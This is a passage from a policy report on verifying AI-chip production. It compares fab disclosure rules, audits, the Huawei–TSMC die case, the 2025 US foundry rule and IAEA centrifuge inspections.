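In 2023 the US government asked for much more, and this time it was offering money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds chip factories in the United States, and NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity CHIPS Incentives Program Commercial Fabrication Facilities* offered up to $38.22 billion in grants. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the Commerce Department and housed the office that ran the programme.)

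Applicants had to list the ten largest customers for each major product, with volumes where known. They also had to map their key suppliers and describe their manufacturing processes, including how mature they were. The financial model had to cover the fab's whole useful life, normally at least 20 years, and forecast revenue from capacity, utilisation, assumed yield and price. An official with those inputs and the number of dies per wafer could work out how many working chips the fab expected to make, which the 2021 questionnaire would not have allowed.

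Yield was a standard input only in the full application. The spreadsheet for preliminary applications was optional. According to NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023), applicants used it to estimate how many wafers a month the fab would sell at full capacity and at what price, and they could mention yield when explaining their estimate. The press sometimes overstated these early requirements. For example, a KED Global article about the spreadsheet listed yield among the data that companies had to submit.

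TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told reporters that some of the conditions on the U.S. grants were "unacceptable". The Taipei Times reported that SK Hynix found the process too demanding and that the South Korean government objected to disclosing technical and financial details that companies usually treat as trade secrets. Some of the objections were about money, because companies that received more than $150 million had to give the government part of any returns well above their forecasts, up to 75% of the grant. TSMC was hoping for $15 billion at the time (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC wants $15 billion in government aid for its U.S. chips plant*).

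NIST sought applicants who would give the government "access to facilities" for experiments and production in national security programmes. This access was for using the fab, not auditing it, and the programme did not give officials a general right to inspect process recipes. Companies could also volunteer process data to a planned national research centre, where it would be pooled with other firms' data.

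NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information* sets out who could see CHIPS Act applications. Federal employees who leak them can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act, contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the CHIPS Act exempts the files from freedom-of-information requests. But the programme office can share an applicant's data with other parts of the government, and the law requires the Commerce Secretary to coordinate with the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, among others. The rules therefore protected TSMC's and Samsung's data from competitors and the public, but some US security agencies could have seen it.

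By December 2024, all five major leading-edge chipmakers had signed award agreements, according to NIST's announcement of Samsung's award of up to $4.745 billion. The Korea Times (2024) reported that TSMC had agreed to share excess profits and, with some exceptions, not to buy back its shares for five years. The public accounts don't show how much of the yield and customer data the companies handed over in the end, or in what form.

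Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) contains an arrangement that might be useful to inspectors. Each year, Intel's accountant would calculate the government's share of the profits and certify the figure, and Intel would send the certificate and supporting evidence to the Commerce Department. The accountant would see far more of Intel's books than the department would. A similar intermediary could check a fab's production records and report only an agreed total, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept an accountant whom the fab had chosen and paid. Intel's arrangement was not tested for long, because the government dropped the profit-sharing terms in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the company.

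### China's licences for rare earths

Foreign companies have faced similar demands from China since April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and related magnets. Manufacturers need these materials for precise electric motors, including those in chipmaking machines. The commerce ministry asked applicants for production details and confidential customer lists, according to Vietnam Agriculture's *China demands sensitive information for rare earth exports, companies warn* (2025). Johnson reports in *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls* that officials also asked some companies for chemical compositions, processing methods and photographs of their production lines.

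The Tribune, summarising a Financial Times report, quotes one critic who saw this as China "getting information officially" instead of trying to steal it. The complaints are about what China might do with the information and don't prove that it has misused any. An export-control office has a reason to ask who will use a product, since a magnet can go into a missile as well as a car. It is less clear why the office would need the buyer's processing methods, which are closer to a recipe than anything in the 2021 questionnaire.

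In October 2025 China announced wider controls, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses (CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*). It then suspended them until 10 November 2026 under a deal with Washington (China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025)). The suspension did not cover the April licensing rules.

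Even Chinese exporters struggled to learn what the rules required. Inside Retail Asia's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026) reported that the ministry gave formulaic answers and would not confirm whether individual products needed a licence. The American questionnaire was at least a published list, so chipmakers could dispute a particular item and win a concession. A fab under an inspection agreement would also want a closed list of questions, because an inspector who could keep requesting documents might eventually piece together the recipe.

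### Audits that fabs already accept

Some outsiders routinely look at a fab's work. The table includes a British centre that examined Huawei's software, because it is the best-documented case of a company showing its secrets to specialists working for a foreign state.

| Arrangement | Who looks | What they see | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's quality audit | The customer's engineers, or auditors it hires | Quality records, parts of the site and results for the customer's own chips | A contract with the foundry |
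| Common Criteria site certification | A licensed laboratory, overseen by a national authority | Access controls, data handling, and how the site accounts for wafers and scrap | Confidentiality agreements, with a short public summary |
| Trusted foundry accreditation | A Pentagon agency | Ownership, staff clearances and handling of sensitive designs | US secrecy and trade-secret law |
| Quantifiable assurance | The Pentagon and its contractors | Selected measurements and records from normal production | The terms of each contract |
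| Huawei's evaluation centre | Security-cleared staff in Britain, employed by Huawei | Source code and equipment | British security clearance and Huawei's confidentiality terms |

A carmaker's auditors want to know whether a chip will still work after ten years in a hot engine bay. They check how the fab trains its staff, traces faults and decides whether to change a step. Much of the evidence is charts showing whether each step stayed within its limits. A fab can remove the units from a chart and still show an auditor that a layer's thickness stayed in range.

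Foundries also share much of their yield data with customers. They commonly sell whole wafers, so a designer such as Nvidia can test the dies and count how many work. Nvidia does not see the yield on Apple's wafers, and neither company receives the foundry's process recipe.

Fabs that make chips for bank cards and passports accept a more thorough audit because their customers fear that someone at the fab could copy a design, alter it or steal spare dies. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a fab can apply to have its site certified. A laboratory sends evaluators to check the locks, the computer network and each wafer's path through the building. A national authority, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, then issues the certificate. Chip designers can rely on it for several products, so the fab doesn't have to show each customer's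 evaluators around separately. TSMC has obtained such certificates for some of its fabs.

The rules on scrap are the most relevant to counting chips. A certified site must account for every sensitive item, working or faulty, each time it passes between teams, and destroy the rejects under supervision. The industry calls this zero balancing. An inspector could use the same records to catch a fab that wrote off 40,000 working chips as scrap. But the evaluators check that the site has a sound procedure and follows it, and they look at samples rather than adding up the fab's whole output. They also assume that the owner wants to stop dishonest employees, and a government that was hiding chips could order the owner to falsify the records.

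Even a careful evaluation with access to secrets can miss a serious fault. In 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that certified security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The chips' evaluators had missed the flaw despite their privileged access. The researchers found it without seeing Infineon's secret software, by studying large numbers of keys that the chips produced.

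### From trusted foundries to measured evidence

The US military worries that a hostile engineer could copy the design of a missile's guidance chip or put a hardware Trojan in it. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency contracted IBM to make such chips in fabs they trusted. The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity later extended the idea to several dozen accredited companies, including designers, mask makers and packaging firms. To accredit a company, the agency looks mainly at who owns it, who works there and how it separates sensitive designs from its other work.

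This approach protects secrets well but limits the choice of fab. In 2015, as IBM was transferring its fabs to Abu Dhabi-owned GlobalFoundries, the US Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon had depended on IBM alone for its most advanced trusted chips. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process. The military had to choose between a fab that met its security rules and the newest technology at one that did not. A trusted workforce also does not prove that every chip is sound, and accreditation does not involve taking each one apart.

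From about 2020 the Pentagon promoted "quantifiable assurance". Officials ask for evidence about each stage of production and estimate how likely it is that someone could have tampered with the chip unnoticed, rather than trusting a fab because its staff have clearances. Commercial fabs already collect much of that evidence to keep their yields up. They measure the width of lines and the thickness of layers, log which machine processed each wafer, and record who opened a design file. A contractor can check these records for a wafer that left its normal route or a layer that doesn't match the others.

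The Pentagon has published little about how often this method would catch a skilled saboteur, so its value remains uncertain. It would appeal to an inspecting party because a fab would not need many new sensors. The logs contain parts of the recipe, but a fab might agree to let software search them on site and release only the anomalies. The Pentagon can probably accept that from an American supplier that wants the military's business. A rival government would want to know whether anyone had falsified the machines' measurements and whether the fab had provided the records for every wafer.

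### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, in 2010. British operators were buying Huawei's equipment for networks that the whole country relied on, and the government wanted to know whether China could use the equipment to spy or to cut the networks off. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who numbered about forty by the late 2010s and held high-level British security clearances. They could read the company's source code.

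In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect checking itself at its UK security evaluation centre. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading role in the centre's senior appointments and set up an oversight board, which the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre later chaired. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the members came from government and the telecoms operators. Ernst & Young audited the evaluation centre's independence each year and reported no major concerns. The evaluation centre told Huawei, the operators and the government about flaws, while the board published an annual summary without details an attacker could use.

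In its 2019 report, the board said that the centre had notified British operators of several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues during the previous year. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Attackers may already know the weaknesses in old copies, and with so many copies a programmer can easily update one and miss another. The cyber agency blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not think that the Chinese state had caused them, but an attacker from any country could still have used them to get in.

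For most of Huawei's products, the centre still could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. To check this, its staff had to rebuild the software from the source code and compare the result with what Huawei had delivered. Huawei's build process was so complicated that it could not reliably produce the same result twice. The board concluded in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. A chip inspector would have the same difficulty confirming that finished chips match a layout file.

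In May 2020 the United States restricted foreign foundries from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. The British cyber agency expected Huawei to switch to other components as a result, and advised that it could no longer be confident of assessing the company's future equipment. In July the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

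The Chinese company Huawei let cleared British specialists read its source code for about a decade, overseen by an intelligence agency, and no leak of the code from the centre where they worked has become public. Huawei wanted to sell in Britain and had to win over a doubtful government. Britain also had no large maker of telecoms networks that could have profited from the code, since its last one, Marconi, had sold most of its business to Sweden's Ericsson. Huawei would probably have been much less willing to show its code to specialists from Sweden, because Ericsson is a competitor.

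### The information or the recipient?

Chipmakers objected least to sharing capacity, delivery times and sales by sector. Their resistance to sharing those figures seems to depend mostly on who would receive them and what the company would get in return. The same is largely true of yield. Foundries let customers learn their yields, and companies that had complained about the US subsidy terms later signed agreements under a programme that included a request for yield data.

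Chipmakers are less free to disclose customer names, because these are partly the customers' secret. TSMC refused to give them even to the US government, although its largest customers are American. Under an agreement, an inspectorate might ask the customers directly, or their contracts might be changed so that foundries could report sales to it in confidence.

The recipe is the clearest case of information that is sensitive no matter who sees it. None of the audits in the table requires a leading foundry to hand over its full recipe. Customers depend on the chips but do not receive the recipe, and the Pentagon sought ways to use commercial fabs without obtaining it. An inspection proposal that required reading the recipe would probably fail even with a better choice of inspector.

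National rivalry makes even less sensitive information harder to share. TSMC's 2021 filing dismayed commentators in China, although it reportedly left out customer details and an analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance* saw little threat in it. US subsidy rules exclude companies with certain ties to China and other "countries of concern", and officials can reject a project if such a company's access to information would create an undue risk. A fab funded by the US government might therefore need an exemption to admit Chinese inspectors, even if that government had negotiated the inspections.

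Foundries would more easily accept inspectors from countries without an advanced chip industry, much as Huawei did with British specialists. The inspectors would need enough training to recognise a false record, and both sides would have to trust them not to pass what they saw to an ally with a competing fab. These conditions would rule out many of the people who know most about chipmaking, since they have usually worked for TSMC, Samsung, Intel or one of their suppliers.

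## Huawei's AI chips: what outsiders learned without entering a fab

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a fab makes without its permission, by buying a chip and taking it apart. In 2024, a teardown of this kind exposed a large breach of US export controls. It also showed that a foundry can have a customer's complete design and still not know who will use the chips.

### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

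TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, then one of China's best AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the discovery on 22 October. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and TSMC said it had supplied none since then.

The dies had apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo, which was not on the US sanctions list, had ordered a chip that reportedly matched the one in the 910B. According to Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions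 Loophole* (2024) said Huawei used such companies to place orders on its behalf.

Before the teardown, some observers had credited the 910B to SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the 910B die and the original Ascend 910 die, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the ban. The newer die had fewer cores and a different layout, and the article described SMIC as the alleged manufacturer. The photographs showed that Huawei had redesigned the chip, but not which fab had made it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* later reported that TechInsights had identified TSMC as the maker. Until then, the mistake had made SMIC look more capable than the evidence justified.

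In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated the number of dies at more than 2 million. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports analysts' estimate of a stockpile of nearly 3 million.

The higher figure is plausible. Sophgo reportedly bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. If each cost $10,000, that would be 50,000 wafers. Each wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's dies, so TSMC would have printed about 4 million. At a yield of 75%, which is believable for a process that TSMC had run for years, 3 million of them would have worked. But only the companies involved know the real price and yield.

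In November 2024 the US Commerce Department reportedly ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. The department added Sophgo to its sanctions list in January 2025. In April 2025 Reuters reported that an investigation could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. It is unclear whether that investigation has ended, or how. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025.

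The teardown came after Huawei had been selling the 910B for more than a year and TSMC had delivered the dies. A verifier who relied on teardowns would have to buy new products as soon as they appeared, and might still find a violation only after the inspected party had built up a stockpile.

### Why the layout file was not enough

TSMC had Sophgo's full layout file, which is more than most inspectors are likely to see. But the file doesn't name the company that will eventually use the chip, and foundry engineers don't normally need to work out what the circuit is for.

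The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described two further obstacles in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and even with permission, it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from the file. The foundry may also not see the finished chip, because a customer can order a die that stays just under a limit on transistors, then pay another company to combine it with other dies in a package that exceeds the limit.

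TSMC might have noticed the resemblance to the Ascend 910, since it had made that chip too. But to search for such resemblances routinely, it would have to compare each customer's secret design with other customers' designs. The purchases were probably a better clue, because a fairly small designer was buying a very large number of big, expensive dies. An agreement that required designers to give inspectors their layout files could therefore expose their most valuable secret without revealing where the chips went.

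### How the 2025 foundry rule works

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers might lie about performance. In January 2025, it issued a rule based on the process generation and the approximate number of transistors, both of which companies in the supply chain can check for themselves.

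1. The foundry looks at the process it used. If it made a logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that are not flat, it must presume that the chip is an AI chip for data centres. Without further evidence, it has to treat the chip as needing a US export licence, whatever the customer has told it.
2. The foundry checks who designed the chip. The presumption does not apply to "approved" designers, which US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. "Authorised" designers from Taiwan and certain other countries also qualified, if they had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country and let the foundry report on them. Since April 2026 a designer has had to apply for approval to use this route, which then lasts 180 days.
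3. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other listed countries, or send it to an approved packaging company. The first list had 24 of these. Whoever packages the chip then attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
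4. If nobody on the list can make that attestation, the presumption stands, and the foundry must follow the rules for an AI chip.

Nobody has to count the transistors. For each die, the rule uses

*approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area*

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number the designer put there. The packager adds up the results for all the dies in the package.

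On a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres, about the size of the 910B's, would count as having 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres, made on a newer process with a density of 200 million, would count as having 20 billion and pass. The packager can work this out without opening the layout file or learning what any part of the circuit does.

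This is similar to an information barrier, because the government receives an answer about one property without receiving the design behind it. But BIS relies on the word of a company it has vetted rather than a reading from a device that both sides have examined.

The formula is crude and overstates the transistor count for a chip whose designer left space unused or used large transistors, so some harmless chips will fail. It also becomes stricter as processes improve. At 300 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 100 square millimetres would reach the 30-billion limit. The higher limits planned for later years partly allow for this.

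The rule protects information about customers and sales less well than it protects designs. Every quarter, foundries must tell BIS which authorised designers they supplied, which products they made for them and how many they sold. They also complete a vetting form, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or a buyer seems to be overpaying. Chipmakers that withheld customer names from the US government in 2021 now have to report some of those names.

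### Where the rule can fail

A packager could make a false attestation, and an approved designer could sell its chips to a prohibited buyer. BIS considers a company's export-control record before listing it and may ask for an on-site review, but it does not measure each package itself. A front company with a well-hidden Chinese owner might also have passed as an authorised designer, especially before April 2026.

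A buyer could connect many chips that each stay below the limit. This would take more space and electricity than using a few large processors, so it would be a poor way to build a leading data centre. It might still be worthwhile for a buyer with no legal alternative.

The rule also works only on companies that need US technology or want to keep American customers. TSMC has strong reasons to comply, but SMIC is already under US sanctions and has little reason to send Washington quarterly reports, so outsiders cannot use the rule to learn how many chips China makes for itself.

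Enforcement has been another weakness. In August 2026, a member of the House of Representatives was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

Three months later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and its effect depends on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

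TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), the change threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, some made on decade-old processes. If the pause lasts, it will show the harm of having no measurement that the government accepts. Even a designer of television chips with nothing to hide needs an affordable way to prove that its product is not an AI processor.

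### Measuring production inside China

For Chinese fabs, outsiders have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence, of which teardowns are the most specific. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a processor that joins two large dies in one package. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

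The samples show that finished Huawei processors are a poor measure of SMIC's output, though there are too few to show what share of all 910Cs contains TSMC dies. Even if SMIC made nothing, a stockpile of 3 million TSMC dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs, depending on how many dies Huawei had already used in the 910B.

Outsiders can separately check Huawei's production by looking at its memory supply. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* predicted that the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's production. An analyst who knew how much of this memory Huawei had stored could estimate the maximum number of processors it could finish. That estimate will become harder as CXMT and other Chinese companies learn to produce the memory.

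Satellite images can show a new fab, its electricity supply and the plants that provide its gases and water. In 2025 the Financial Times published images of three chip sites in Shenzhen that it linked to Huawei. An analyst can follow construction in such images and estimate the size of the production floor, but cannot see which process is running or how many dies work.

Trade records help outsiders estimate how much chipmaking equipment China has. Customs authorities publish the value of imported equipment, and toolmakers report their sales by region. For example, China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. But these figures cover many fabs, include machines for older chips, and leave out purchases from Chinese toolmakers. Imports of specialised chemicals might show whether a fab is busy, but many of these chemicals are used in several processes, and companies can stockpile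 some of them.

SMIC reports its revenue, total capacity and the share of that capacity in use to its shareholders. It no longer breaks down revenue by process generation, which is what outsiders would most want to know. Huawei has no listed shares and publishes even less about its chips.

The public estimates vary widely and do not all count the same thing.

| Estimate | What it counts | Where it comes from |
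|---|---|---|
| At most 200,000 | Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, speaking to Congress in June 2025 |
| About 300,000 | Ascend 910C processors in 2025 | Implied by Huawei's reported plan to double output |
| About 600,000 | Ascend 910C processors in 2026 | Huawei's reported plan, in Particle.news |
| Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascend products in 2026 | Huawei's reported plan, in Particle.news |

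The plans for 2026 are consistent with each other, since 600,000 processors with two dies each would need 1.2 million dies and leave up to 400,000 for other products. But they are targets, not measurements of what Huawei made.

SMIC's output is even less certain. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. With 80 dies on a wafer, SMIC would need to process about 50,000 wafers to make 1.6 million working dies at a 40% yield, or 100,000 at 20%. If Huawei used TSMC dies from its stockpile, SMIC would need to process fewer wafers, perhaps far fewer. Even someone who knew exactly how many Ascend processors Huawei had sold could therefore badly misjudge how many wafers SMIC had processed.

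### The chips without a known owner

Analysts have also tried to account for AI chips worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Without inspecting any fabs, Epoch traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

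Most of the remaining chips are probably not hidden, since a university or a small cloud company may own a few hundred without announcing it. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips and would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

By their figures, 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts, so a million in one place would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. A data centre of that size would be very hard to hide. But an owner could spread the chips over a thousand one-megawatt sites, where the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel.

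Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location. The facilities in Epoch's separate data centre catalogue house only about 15% of the 20.2 million, partly because Epoch looked only for the largest ones.

A more basic problem is that the account starts from an estimate of how many chips exist. If a fab made chips in secret and nobody included them in the 20.2 million, they would not be among the missing 4.5 million either, and a better list of owners would not correct the total.

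### Could a state hide a leading-edge fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and that this will probably remain true for the next few years. This is their judgement, and they do not test it against intelligence data. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The judgement seems right for a completely new fab at the level of TSMC's best. Such a fab costs $20 billion or more, draws over 100 megawatts, and needs hundreds of specialised machines, steady deliveries of gases and chemicals, and thousands of staff, many of whom have worked elsewhere in the industry. Someone would probably notice the building, the purchases or the recruitment. Proving what the site makes would be harder, since a government could describe it as a fab for display drivers or car chips.

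A state would have an easier time hiding advanced production inside a known fab. It could switch older lithography machines from 28-nanometre chips to 7-nanometre ones, and the building would look the same from outside. The owner would need more etching and deposition machines, but an analyst without access to the site might not notice them.

China may also become less dependent on foreign machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled most of a factory floor and had not yet produced a working chip. A prototype is much easier to conceal than a fab that runs day and night, but ASML's customer list may not always show where every EUV machine is.

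### What toolmakers' records would reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Tracking equipment would become more important if smaller fabs could make dangerous quantities of chips. Toolmakers already know where they delivered each machine. They also know a good deal about what happens to the most complex machines after delivery, because they service them and supply spare parts. A chipmaker that moved an EUV machine to an undeclared site would struggle to run it for long without ASML's help.

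A full sales register would carry the same risks as a fab's equipment list, but for every fab at once. A competing toolmaker could also see which products were selling best and where it might offer a lower price. A rival foundry could learn of an expansion a year or more before the new line opened. An unusual number of etching machines might suggest which new transistor or memory structure a fab was preparing.

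To reveal less, the parties could register only lithography machines, since no advanced fab can work without them. Inspectors would get each machine's site and serial number, but not its price, accessories or settings. A trusted body could hold the records and report only a machine that had gone missing or appeared at an undeclared site. Inspectors could still estimate the maximum number of wafers a site could process, so the foundry would reveal something about its capacity.

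Older machines would be harder to track. Brokers resell them, owners take them apart for spares, and Chinese fabs bought many before export controls tightened. An agreement would need an initial inventory of these machines as well as records of new sales. It would also have to cover Chinese toolmakers, or a secret fab could buy from them. The Chinese government would then have to disclose how many lithography machines its industry could build, which is one of the things the US government would most like to know.

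## Uranium enrichment plants: inspecting a secret industrial process

Uranium enrichment plants are probably the closest precedent for inspecting a fab. Their owners guard the machines as trade secrets and governments guard them for national security, but international inspectors have been going inside the plants since the 1980s.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need about 3.5% uranium-235, while weapons usually contain about 93%. To raise the share, operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier gas drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly enriched, and pipes carry this enriched gas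 to the next machine. Engineers call a connected group of centrifuges a cascade, and the room that houses it a cascade hall.

The same machines can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. An IAEA expert group (2005) noted that enriching uranium to 3.5% takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Governments still want the technology for military purposes. In July 2026 Britain asked Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that runs a commercial plant at Capenhurst, to support the country's military enrichment programme (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026).

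In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite) describes his later sales of enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Urenco's owners were preparing to sell their shares, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) argued that the three governments, not the shareholders, were ultimately responsible for protecting the know-how. Like TSMC, Urenco could not decide alone what to show a foreign inspector.

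The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, including some that might want their own centrifuge plants, but a state can refuse individual inspectors. The expert group said that inspectorates also prefer to keep their own staff away from knowledge that could help someone build a bomb. Rival states inspecting each other's fabs would not share this interest in secrecy, because each would want to make better chips.

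### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

At first, inspectors at centrifuge plants had to stay outside the cascade halls, according to a 1985 IAEA handbook. They could check uranium cylinders entering and leaving the plant, but not whether someone had rearranged the pipes inside the halls to make weapons-grade material. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used released American, British and German documents to show that disagreements, particularly over access, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

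In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The work took two and a half years (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

The six were on friendly terms but still struggled to agree. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared Urenco's secrets, so each had a stake in what the others disclosed. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would settle their own inspection terms for the plant at Almelo. Inspecting a fab could cause similar disputes, because a government that let inspectors in would also be exposing the secrets of toolmakers and chip designers in other countries.

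In the American contribution to the negotiations, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They combined detectors, places to put them and rules about who would handle them, which gave 290 possible arrangements. They judged 84 of these relevant and merged them into ten options, including the five below. They had not yet established how well any of them would work.

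| Option | What inspectors would do | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor inspection | Walk among the centrifuges with portable radiation detectors, every week to every month | Greatest exposure, but also the best chance of detecting misuse |
| Fixed detectors in the hall | Install radiation detectors and return every three to twelve months to check them | Some exposure, but less than with frequent floor inspections |
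| Overhead crane | Take measurements from a crane above the machines, every week to every month | Limited exposure, because inspectors stay off the floor |
| Measurements by plant staff | Wait outside while employees use sealed instruments | Little exposure, but inspectors need proof of where employees took each reading |
| Rooftop detectors | Measure radiation through the roof | Little exposure, because inspectors seldom go inside |

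Gordon and colleagues also considered having an employee carry a video camera around the plant on the inspector's instructions. They rejected the idea because the operator would control the camera and could misrepresent what it was filming. A fab that offered a video tour instead of a visit would face the same objection.

Another possibility was to keep inspectors out of the hall and monitor everything that crossed its boundary. The IAEA handbook called this "complex, costly and intrusive". Inspectors would have had to watch every pipe and doorway constantly, which might have disturbed the operator more than an occasional visit would.

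### Two hours' notice

On 4 February 1983, the project chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, combined with regular checks outside them. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the same terms should apply to every country with the technology, so that no company would have to reveal more than its competitors did. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls still negotiating the details with the participants in 1985.

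According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors typically ask to enter the hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities, and do so 4 to 14 times a year. Some countries don't allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. The IAEA decides how often it visits by estimating how long an operator would need to rearrange a cascade and then make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

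To make weapons-grade uranium, an operator would have to connect more centrifuges in series and fewer in parallel, or pass the same gas through the cascade repeatedly. Either method would require changes to the pipework or new places to feed in and withdraw gas. Inspectors look for these changes by comparing the cascade hall with reference photographs. They can also measure radiation from the pipes and put seals on valves that should stay shut.

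The photographs are sensitive, so they stay at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Inspectors do not see the rotors, the bearings or the small tubes that draw off the gas, which are inside the centrifuge's casing. Operators can cover instrument displays and generally refuse to have surveillance cameras in the hall. They seldom let inspectors take gas samples there, although the rules allow it in principle.

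Staff can presumably cover a few displays in two hours, but not dismantle an illicit cascade and remove every trace of it. The arrangement therefore depends on cheating taking longer to hide than legitimate secrets.

### Weighing uranium without opening the machine

Most of the inspectors' work takes place outside the cascade hall. For a fairly small plant, the IAEA handbook allowed 12 person-days a year for unannounced visits and 104 for stocktaking and other routine inspections. The basic calculation is

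*unexplained difference = opening stock + uranium received − uranium shipped − closing stock*

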